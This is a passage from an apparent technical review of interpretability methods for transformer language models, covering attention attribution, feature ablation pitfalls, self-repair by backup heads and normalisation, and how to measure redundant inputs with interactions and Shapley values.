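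$$r_j=s_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}s_k.$$

This measure is linear, so the contributions of different features add up exactly. A query feature that raises every score equally contributes zero, as it should. Any token with attention weight above the equal share, $1/n$, has positive relative attention.

The reverse does not hold. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 3 and −5, the average of B and C is −1, so A has a relative attention of 3. Its weight is only 0.27, less than an equal share, because B receives nearly all the rest. The average counts B and C equally, although C receives almost no weight.

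Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep the softmax and use integrated gradients instead. This method scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each contribution's effect on the chosen weight along the way. If a feature contributes $c_k$ to the score of each token $k$, its credit for the weight on token $j$ is

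$$\int_0^1 a_j(t)\Big(c_j-\sum_k a_k(t)\,c_k\Big)\,dt,$$

where $a_k(t)$ is the weight that token $k$ would have if all the scores were multiplied by $t$. Each competitor now counts in proportion to its weight at that point. The credits of all the contributions sum to $a_j-1/n$, the difference between the actual weight and an equal share.

Suppose that in the last example a query feature lowers C's score by 3 and doesn't change the scores of A and B. Relative attention attributes 1.5 of A's 3 points to this feature. Integrated gradients credit it with about 0.06 in attention weight. Removing the feature raises C's score to −2 and lowers A's weight by about 0.001. Integrated gradients still overstate the effect of the removal because they start from equal weights, where C receives a substantial share of the attention.

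Franco and colleagues use these credits only to choose the order of removal. They remove the highest-ranked contribution, recalculate the true attention weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times an equal share. The final weight is therefore exact for that head. The set of removed contributions may not be the smallest possible, because they don't update the ranking after each removal.

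The method uses a standard matrix decomposition (the singular value decomposition), with no autoencoder, to split the combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions. Each direction on the query side interacts with exactly one on the key side. The method removes signals, where a signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. On the key side, it removes a signal from every token the head reads, so it can change all the scores, unlike removing a feature from one token's key.

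Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". A circuit here is the network of components traced for one prompt. For Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. For GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 205 components to 85. The new circuits agreed with published reference circuits about as well as the old ones did. The researchers also changed how they defined the candidate signals, so integrated gradients may account for only part of the reduction.

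They also found that a head can use different signals for the same task. In GPT-2 Small, one head that copies the correct name relies on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair" when that name comes second, and on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. Removing a feature may therefore stop the head from copying the name in one kind of prompt but have no effect in the other. The descriptions are tentative. Another language model wrote and judged them, and the share that passed a statistical test ranged from 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small to 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

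### When a feature removal goes wrong

The most common mistake is to remove only some of the features that represent a property. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split the property into several more specific features. Removing one would leave the others in place.

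A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for American cities may fail to activate on "New York" because New York has its own feature. Subtracting the general feature there changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that New York is an American city. Removing related features as a group helps, but a larger group is more likely to include something unrelated to that fact.

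A direction can also capture more than the intended feature. A probe for city names may partly respond to capital letters, and it can succeed even if the model never uses the direction it finds. One check is to test whether other properties are still readable after the subtraction. Another is to remove an unrelated feature that changes the token's attention score by a similar amount. If both removals have the same effect on the output, redistribution of attention weight is a likely explanation.

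If an experimenter passes a vector through an autoencoder, deletes one feature and gives the rebuilt vector to the model, the model loses the reconstruction error along with the feature, so the measured effect may not come from the feature alone. Subtracting $\alpha_fu_f$ from the original vector keeps the error in place, but the error may itself contain part of the property. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so there were hardly any features to remove.

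Finally, an estimate based on the original run may be inaccurate when the removal is large. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99 and a feature supplies 5 points of its score. Extrapolating from the gradient at the original scores gives a weight of 0.94 after the feature is removed, but the actual weight is 0.40.

Attribution graphs have a similar limit. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the 18-layer model and the graph's fixed version of it, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, especially in size, and the researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation is the cause.

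## Following the change through later layers

Removing a token or feature changes one attention layer directly, and later layers then compute from its changed output. Attention carries the change to other positions, while some later components amplify it and others offset it. The effect on the model's answer can therefore be much larger or smaller than the immediate change in the attention head.

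### How a change spreads

Suppose an experimenter masks a token in one layer, for the query at position $i$ only. At the end of the attention block, only the vector at position $i$ has changed. In most models, the same layer's MLP processes the changed vector next. In Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and the MLP take the same input in parallel, so the change first reaches an MLP in the next layer.

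The MLP responds nonlinearly. In the earlier example, a head gave tokens A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its output was 1.4. Suppose a neuron in the MLP takes that output, $h$, as input and computes $\max(0,h-1)$, which is zero unless $h$ exceeds 1.

| Intervention | Head's output | Neuron's output | Change in neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A masked | 0.50 | 0 | −0.40 |
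| A's value zeroed | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
| B masked | 1.57 | 0.57 | +0.17 |
| B's value zeroed | 1.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

Masking A and zeroing its value change the head's output by different amounts, but both switch the neuron off, so its output is the same either way. Half the change from masking A would also have switched it off. The size of the change in the head's output therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the neuron's output changes.

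The next attention layer computes a new query, key and value from the vector at position $i$. The new query can change the scores of all the tokens that position $i$ reads. At a later position $p$, only the score for position $i$ changes, because $p$'s own query and all the other keys are the same as before. If the weight on position $i$ goes from $a$ to $a'$ and its value from $v$ to $v'$, the head's output at $p$ changes by

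$$a'(v'-v)+(a'-a)(v-m),$$

where $m$ is the weighted mean of the other values. The first term is the change in content. The second is a new redistribution, at a position where the experimenter masked nothing. With $a=0.5$, $a'=0.4$, $v=1$, $v'=0.6$ and $m=0$, the terms are −0.16 and −0.10, and the output falls from 0.50 to 0.24. One layer further on, this formula no longer applies, because the vectors at all positions from $i$ onward may have changed.

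The causal mask keeps positions before $i$ unchanged. With full attention, the change can reach every later position in one more layer. If each position can attend only to the $w$ most recent positions, including itself, the change advances by at most $w-1$ positions per layer.

The number of routes keeps growing with each layer, even after the change has reached every position. If the last position is ten places after position $i$, the change can reach it by one route with one layer left, 11 with two, 66 with three and 92,378 with ten. These counts distinguish routes only by the change's position after each layer. Each step can also go through different heads, so the true number is far larger.

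A change at any position except the last can affect the next token only through at least one more attention layer. If an experimenter blocks attention only from the last position, as Geva and colleagues did, the change stays in that position until the model generates more text. The effects of masking a token for every query are harder to follow because many positions change at once.

A change that can reach every later component may affect few of them noticeably. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in example prompts, one later attention layer greatly increased its direct contribution to the top-ranked token, while the other attention layers hardly changed theirs. This measurement covers only direct contributions to that token, so the layers may have changed in other ways.

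### Backup heads

The best-studied case of compensation is in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how this model predicts "Mary" in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification. Attention heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. If an experimenter knocks them out, other heads, called backup name movers, start copying the name instead.

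Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups make up for. Removing three name movers lowered the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits, only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, increasing gradually as the researchers removed more name movers.

To test whether this rise preserved the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The preference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37, so this comparison does not clearly distinguish the known backups from other heads. The result was clearer for eight heads chosen by how much their importance grew after the removal. Holding those fixed lowered the preference by 0.90.

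The backups respond to the loss of these particular heads more than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. After each removal, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew. When the name movers were removed, this ranking identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the matched sets were removed, the score was 0.40.

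The trigger for the backup heads is less clear. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, even when the model is intact. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying the name in the test sentences too. This suggests that both groups of heads respond to the same signal, and that the name movers normally remove it after they act.

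Components between the removed heads and their backups may also help trigger the backup response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier information. Removing these heads completely increased the direct contribution of selected backups. Removing their output only from the inputs of selected later heads left the backups' contribution almost the same or slightly lower, so the loss of direct input was not enough to cause the response.

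Evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with the amount of compensation each head carried in 12 tests covering four groups of heads. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the heads they selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

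### Suppression that relaxes

Removing a component can also have a small effect because a later component had been partly cancelling its output. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example in which one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The smaller drop looks like repair, although no other component has replaced the lost contribution.

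*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that behaves this way, head 7 of layer 10. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. If an experimenter removes the heads that made the prediction, head 7 has nothing left to suppress. In one narrow task, this effect accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation.

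*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* shows the same process step by step. As ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one by one, copy suppression weakened until it almost vanished, and the backup heads contributed more.

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in their language model, Chinchilla, lowered the logit of the top-ranked token. When the researchers replaced an attention layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, these MLPs lowered the logit less, and other attention layers contributed more to it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

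Later attention layers supplied more of the response when the removal was in an early layer. After a removal in layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs, and the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the later response. This close relation is consistent with a component that subtracts a fixed share of its input.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few MLP neurons produced much of the compensation for a removed head. They removed one late attention head from Llama-7B and examined the 2 per cent of tokens where it had contributed most. In over 40 per cent of these cases, one of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least a tenth of the head's contribution. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

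### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Compensation can occur even when no later head or MLP responds. If a removal shortens the final vector, the last normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Let $S$ be its divisor in the original run and $S'$ the divisor after the removal. For a head whose output goes straight to the final vector, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

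where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it and the removal reduces $S$ by about 2 per cent, so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. A small rescaling has offset more than a third of the loss, because it acts on the whole logit.

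The same rescaling changes the difference between two similar logits less than it changes a single logit. If the next-best token has a logit of 9, the gap between it and the top token grows only from 1 to 1.02.

Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again on the 2 per cent of tokens where its contribution was largest. They replaced its output with zero, with its average output, or with its output for unrelated text (resample ablation). The divisor fell for all of these tokens with zeroing, for 99 per cent with averaging and for 91 per cent with resampling. Zeroing another last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Pythia has no attention or MLP after that point, so only the normalisation could have caused the rise.

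By one rough estimate, rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The estimate covers only the tokens where each head contributed most, and each token's percentage was limited to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average.

Changes in normalisation only partly explain the backup behaviour in the indirect-object circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their original values, the importance of the known backup heads still grew about 80 per cent as much as when the factors could change.

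### From heads to tokens

All these studies remove heads, neurons or layers, so their percentages do not apply to removing a token. The same mechanisms can still operate when a token is removed, because a later component responds to the vector it receives, regardless of what changed that vector.

Rescaling carries over most directly. It will offset part of a token's effect whenever removing the token shortens the final vector. If masking a token weakens a prediction that later components were suppressing, those components will also suppress it less.

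If the experimenter masks "Mary" only in the name mover heads, backup heads can compensate by reading the name and copying it. If the experimenter masks it in every head and layer, the backup heads can compensate only if another position supplies the same information.

Kamath and colleagues saw similar compensation between heads when they altered features in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Other tokens in the same softmax can also compensate for a removal before any later layer responds.

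### Recovery from corrupted inputs

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, September 2026) comes closer to removing tokens, because it damages the input text. Garg and Beck trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced some of the numbers in test sequences, but never the last one. Their ten-layer model gave the right next number 94.9 per cent of the time with a tenth of the numbers set to 0, 67.0 per cent with three tenths replaced, and 22.6 per cent with half replaced.

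To find where the corruption affected the output, researchers ran the model on a corrupted sequence and restored the original vectors at some positions. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct number's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect. Restoring the last position eventually had the largest effect, 17 times that of the other uncorrupted positions.

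By the later layers, attention has copied the effects of a damaged token to other positions, so restoring the vector at its original position no longer helps much. The same general shift appeared in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, tested on reading and multiple-choice questions.

This shift alone is not evidence of repair, because any left-to-right transformer must bring the information it uses to the last position, whether its answer is right or wrong. Garg and Beck also measured the absolute change in the logit, which does not show whether the restored vector helped or hurt.

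Garg and Beck tested whether recovery depended on particular heads by making selected heads give equal attention weight to all the tokens they read. With three tenths of the numbers replaced, doing this to all eight heads of one layer lowered accuracy only from 67.0 to 65.0 per cent. They conclude that no single layer's heads are responsible for the recovery. However, heads with equal weights still pass on the average of the value vectors. The 65.0 per cent is also an average over ten choices of layer, so one layer could have lowered accuracy by 20 points if the others had no effect.

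The researchers also compared cases where the model recovered with cases where it failed. They moved the vector at the last position in steps from its original state to its corrupted one, and used the gradient at the original state to predict the change in the logit. The predictions were close for small steps, but for the full step, the errors were up to about eight times as large in failed cases as in successful ones.

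Garg and Beck attribute this to stronger curvature in the later computation. They argue that larger displacements alone cannot explain it, because the ratio between the two errors grew with the size of the step. But simple curvature would make both errors grow with the square of the step, so their ratio would stay constant. The growing ratio must come from more complicated nonlinear effects, which larger displacements could also produce.

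### A learned function or a by-product

Self-repair does not require dropout, since Chinchilla was trained without it and still compensated. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, which would reward a model for having spare components. According to McGrath and colleagues, the researchers who discovered the backup heads suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally break a component, so that a model benefits from having others that can replace it. Garg and Beck's small models don't settle the question either. They were trained only on clean sequences, but with dropout at a rate of 0.1, so some internal signals were missing during training.

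Training can change how much a model compensates. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained GPT-2 Small further on the indirect-object task and found that compensation for one name mover increased steadily until an abrupt shift. The study measured compensation in logits, and the same training strengthened the circuit, so compensation may have increased because there was more to compensate for, rather than because training rewarded compensation itself.

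Garg and Beck found a more direct benefit from training on damaged inputs. Their ten-layer model's accuracy originally fell to one half at 40 per cent corruption. After further training on sequences with half the numbers replaced, it fell that far only at 90 per cent, and accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. A model can therefore learn to recover from damaged inputs, but that ability is useful in ordinary operation, unlike the ability to survive the loss of a head.

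Compensation for a removed head may be a by-product. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. Suppression plausibly serves another purpose, since McDougall and colleagues found that it improves calibration, meaning that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right. Suppression would then be worth learning even if nobody ever removed a head.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for backup heads. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines a draft of the answer to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the output of the first to do it also indicates that the task is done. If that head is removed, the indication is missing and a later head does the task instead. In support, they found heads in GPT-2 Medium that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. However,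 they had the impression that later heads do not compensate in this way for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the stronger claim that compensation already occurs in the intact model. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer.

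The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their original activation, which they label $\lambda=1$, to their activation for the opposite statement, $\lambda=-1$. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the correct answer. A direction that switched on only after damage would show no response at first and then rise. Most of them instead followed a straight line,

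$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of direction $r$'s contribution that does not depend on the altered neurons, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the direction responds to them. A negative slope means that the direction opposes the neurons' signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half-steps with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range.

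In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues measured a group of backup heads that already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and the group's contribution grew gradually as name movers disappeared. They call backup heads dormant, but their results fit a continuous response at least as well as a switch.

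Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's higher figure is compatible with this because they deleted heads, which shortens the final vector. Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations for their opposites, which doesn't necessarily shorten it.

The evidence that the response is linear is limited. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text and chose directions that write words related to truth, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes may not be typical. Five steps are too few to rule out other smooth curves, and the response levelled off beyond $\lambda=-1$. A fixed slope also does not explain why training produced it. The by-product explanation is well supported for rescaling and suppression, but for backup heads it is still only the more likely explanation.

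### Signs of compensation

A small total effect beside a large direct effect is the clearest sign. Rushing and Nanda define the amount of compensation as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, later changes have restored 0.3. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, later changes have lowered it further. A token's direct effect has to be calculated separately from the removal. Comparing direct and total effects is of little use in early layers, where McGrath and colleagues found that removals had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

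It is best to compare the direct effect with the change in the logit prompt by prompt. For some heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the two across 5,000 tokens. On some tokens, the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the correct logit rose after the removal. An average would combine these cases with others where the logit fell substantially.

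A result that changes with the kind of ablation is another warning, though not proof. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which statement the model was given. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, setting the activation to zero corresponds to $\lambda=-3$ for the true statement, well past the value for the false one. For the false statement it corresponds to $\lambda=+3$, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Components that respond to this neuron will therefore respond differently to zeroing than to replacement with the average, even if they work the same way in both runs.

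For tokens, the equivalent check is to compare masking, value zeroing and replacement with several alternatives in the same layer. These methods also change the head's output by different amounts, so the experimenter should compare the immediate changes first. If those changes are nearly the same, the later response will be similar too. Later computation is responsible for any differences in the final effects that the immediate changes do not explain, as in the robot-control model, where masking disturbed the attention layers more but the actions less. Repeating the removal with the final normalisation held fixed shows how much of such a difference comes from rescaling.

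## Testing whether several inputs can replace one another

A backup head that compensates for a removed head does so in a later layer. Two tokens that the same head reads can also replace each other. Removing only one of them then changes nothing, even if the head's output depends entirely on the pair.

### Two tokens that hide each other

In Edin and colleagues' toy head, tokens A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking A or B alone leaves the output at 1, but masking both gives C all the weight and the output falls to 0. C's original weight must actually be slightly above zero, because the softmax cannot rescale a weight of exactly zero. Value zeroing detects A and B separately, since zeroing either value lowers the output by 0.5.

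Gradients miss them too. Let $z$ be the model's output and let $g_k$ be the rate at which $z$ changes when weight $a_k$ rises and the other weights stay fixed. In the toy head, $g_k$ is simply the value $v_k$. Raising the score $s_j$ raises $a_j$ at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_ja_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_kg_k\Big).$$

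Suppose that a group of interchangeable tokens all have the same rate $g$, and that the remaining tokens hold a total weight of $\varepsilon$ with an average rate of $\bar g$. The sum in the brackets is then $(1-\varepsilon)g+\varepsilon\bar g$, and for each token in the group

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,\varepsilon\,(g-\bar g).$$

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so does the gradient, however much the output depends on the group as a whole.

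When tokens A, B and C have attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the output is 0.99. Masking A or B alone lowers it by 0.0098, while masking both lowers it by 0.99, about 50 times the sum of the separate effects. The gradients are 0.005 for A and for B, and −0.010 for C. Ranking the tokens by gradient size therefore puts C first, although its value is zero.

A small gradient doesn't prove that a token has a substitute, because the gradient is also small when one token has nearly all the attention weight. Removing one token at a time detects a dominant token like this, but neither this test nor the gradient detects a pair of duplicates.

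### How common this is in language models

Edin and colleagues searched for this pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ranked attention weights by $g_ja_j$ and kept the sets of weights that contained at least one from the top 1 per cent and at least two tokens with weights above 0.01. The rates $g_k$ of those tokens also had to be nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean.

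They then removed the two largest attention scores in each set, first separately and then together. For Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a document, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They saw similar results with other models and datasets, and with three scores instead of two. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

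The gap is expected, because the researchers selected cases with nearly equal rates, where the formula predicts one. When they loosened the limit on how much the rates could differ, the added cases showed a smaller gap. The informative result is that every input contains cases with nearly equal rates. These may still be a small share of the total, since a FEVER text has 336 tokens on average and Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, so one text produces about 170,000 sets of weights.

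### A higher temperature in the backward pass

To stop the gradient from vanishing, Edin and colleagues divide every score by a temperature of 2 and recompute the softmax when calculating gradients (the backward pass). The model's output does not change. The division makes the weights more even, so tokens outside the interchangeable group receive a larger share and $\varepsilon$ rises.

In the example, the weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The gradient formula then gives 0.031 each for A and B, which is six times the original figure but still far below the joint effect of 0.99. The method is therefore better suited to ranking tokens than to predicting how much the output will change. It also raises the gradient of a lone token with a weight of 0.99, from 0.010 to 0.083, so an improvement in the rankings could come from tokens that have large weights but no substitute.

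The full method, GIM, also holds the normalisation factors fixed in the backward pass and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, such as queries and keys. Edin and colleagues tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits. One score measures how well the model performs when only the highest-ranked connections remain, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On this score, GIM averaged 2.13, and the best competing method with results on every task averaged 1.56.

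A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so GIM's score of 2.13 means the parts it selected favour the correct answer more strongly than the whole model does. GIM is evidently good at separating helpful connections from harmful ones. On a second score, which measures distance from the full model's performance, it tied with the best competitor at 0.07. Edin and colleagues consider that score flawed because it penalises a method for finding connections that work against the correct answer.

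Their tests on input tokens show what each of the three changes adds. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with a blank, a few more at a time, and measured the average relative fall in the output. A better ranking should produce a larger fall. Averaging the published results over five models and six datasets gives a fall of 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the higher temperature, 0.55 without the fixed normalisation, and 0.36 without the halved gradients.

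The higher temperature helps slightly more in the reverse test, which blanks the lowest-ranked tokens and should change the output little. The average there is 0.29 with the higher temperature and 0.32 without it. Qwen-2.5 1.5B, however, did better without it on five of the six datasets in both tests, and its first score on FEVER rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

Adding only the higher temperature to an ordinary gradient method gave inconsistent results. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it raised the first score from 0.18 to 0.35 for Llama-3.2 1B but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.25 for Llama-3.2 3B. Edin and colleagues call the temperature a naive solution because it assumes that every disturbance affects all the interchangeable scores at once. They also say they cannot fully explain why each change helps. On this evidence, interchangeable tokens exist, but correcting for them accounts for little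 of the method's success.

### Removing and restoring

An experimenter can remove several inputs at once and then put them back one by one, instead of adjusting the gradient. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why putting the inputs back matters. They sort the ways several components can feed into another one into three types, named after logic gates. Any one input is enough in an OR gate, all the inputs are necessary in an AND gate, and each input contributes its own amount in an ADDER gate.

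Removing one input from an intact AND or ADDER gate changes the result, but removing one from an OR gate does not. If all the inputs are corrupted and the experimenter restores one, the result changes in an OR or ADDER gate, but not in an AND gate, because its other inputs are still corrupted. Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests. Inputs that have an effect only when removed belong to AND gates, those that have an effect only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that have an effect in both tests belong to ADDER gates.

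Tokens A and B, which each have an attention weight of 0.495, act almost like an OR gate. Masking only A lowers the head's output by 0.0098, but when both are masked, unmasking A raises the output from 0 to 0.98.

The labels depend on the thresholds the experimenter sets for counting a change as an effect. If the threshold for restoration is stricter than the one for removal, an ADDER input can pass only the removal test and look like part of an AND gate. Real effects also vary in degree, so the sizes of the removal and restoration effects are more useful than the label.

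Searching for a circuit by removal alone can also miss inputs that can replace one another. Many methods test connections one at a time and permanently discard those that don't matter. With an OR gate, where either input is enough, such a search discards the first input it reaches and keeps the other, which has become necessary. The result depends on the search order, and checking the circuit's output doesn't reveal the omission because it still matches the model's. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate effects from gradients find neither input. Similarly, a short list of tokens that is enough to produce the answer may leave out others that would have worked just as well. Removing the whole list from the full prompt is a better check, because the list is incomplete if the answer survives.

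### Measuring the interaction

Let $f$ be the measurement in the intact run, $f_{-A}$ its value without input A, and $f_{-AB}$ its value without A and B. The interaction is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

$$I_{AB}=(f-f_{-AB})-(f-f_{-A})-(f-f_{-B})=f_{-A}+f_{-B}-f-f_{-AB}.$$

The next table gives the results for two inputs that together raise the output from 0 to 1.

| How the inputs combine | Loss without one | Loss without both | Gain from restoring one | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
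|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Effects add (ADDER) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two tokens can have a positive interaction even when they supply different information. In the earlier head with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, masking A and B together lowered the output by 2.4, while their separate effects added up to a loss of only 0.73, so the interaction is 1.67. A and B have different values, but when only one of them is masked, the other still receives most of the weight, which would go to C if both were masked. With value zeroing the interaction is zero, so redistribution must have caused the interaction under masking.

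The measured interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose that two tokens each add 3 to the difference between the logits of the only two possible answers, and that the difference is 0 without them. On the logit scale, the effects add and the interaction is zero. On the probability scale, removing one token lowers the correct answer from 0.998 to 0.953, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. The joint loss is more than five times the sum of the two separate losses, which looks like redundancy but occurs only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Calculating interactions from logit differences is therefore safer.

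### Choosing which inputs to remove together

Testing every combination of inputs is impractical for most prompts. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about $10^{30}$ subsets. Testing only pairs can also miss inputs that replace one another. If three passages state the same fact, removing any two leaves the third, so every pair appears to have no effect.

It is cheaper to begin with a group of likely substitutes:

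1. Choose the candidates. Passages that state the same fact are the obvious ones. Within a head, look for tokens that hold substantial weight and have similar rates $g_k$, meaning that they push the answer in the same direction by similar amounts. A token with a large direct contribution but almost no leave-one-out effect is also suspicious.
2. Remove the whole group at once. If the output hardly changes, either the group doesn't matter or another substitute lies outside it. To find one, keep the group masked and look for tokens whose individual effects have grown.
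3. Remove each candidate on its own from the intact prompt.
4. Remove the whole group again and restore each candidate on its own. Candidates that matter here but not in step 3 can replace one another.
5. Remove a control group with a similar total attention weight.

For $k$ candidates, this procedure takes $2k+2$ runs, including the intact run but not the control. Ten candidates need 22 runs, whereas testing every subset would take 1,024. The shorter procedure can miss more complicated arrangements, such as one passage that replaces two others only when both are missing. If steps 3 and 4 give confusing results, the next step is to test the pairs within the group.

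All the runs should use the same removal method and keep the remaining tokens at their original positions. Masking tokens in a single head tests whether they can replace one another in that head, while masking them in every layer tests whether any one of them is enough for the whole model.

### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a group's total effect among its members. They average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If $N$ is the set of $k$ inputs under test and $f(S)$ is the measurement when only those in $S$ are present, input $j$ receives

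$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big].$$

The rest of the prompt stays in place throughout. In the toy head, adding A before B raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after B changes nothing, so A's Shapley value is 0.5. B's is the same, and the two sum to the total effect of 1. Their leave-one-out effects would both be 0.

An exact calculation for $k$ passages needs $2^k$ runs, which is a manageable 1,024 for 10 passages but more than a million for 20. Sampling random orders instead takes about $k$ runs per order. Many of those runs use prompts that are missing most of the text, and the model may behave unusually on such prompts.

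A more basic limitation is that each input receives 0.5 in the last column of the table whether either one alone is enough, both are necessary, or their effects add. A Shapley value divides the effect fairly in one sense, but a user can't predict from it what will happen if a passage is removed. It should be reported with the interaction or the separate removal effects.

The division of credit also depends on what counts as one input. If two publishers each supply a document with the answer, each receives half the credit. If one of them submits its document twice, and any one of the three copies is enough, each copy receives a third and that publisher's share rises to two thirds. Grouping all documents from one source before the calculation prevents this, but measuring the model's behaviour can't show whether that grouping is fair.

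### Who gets the credit

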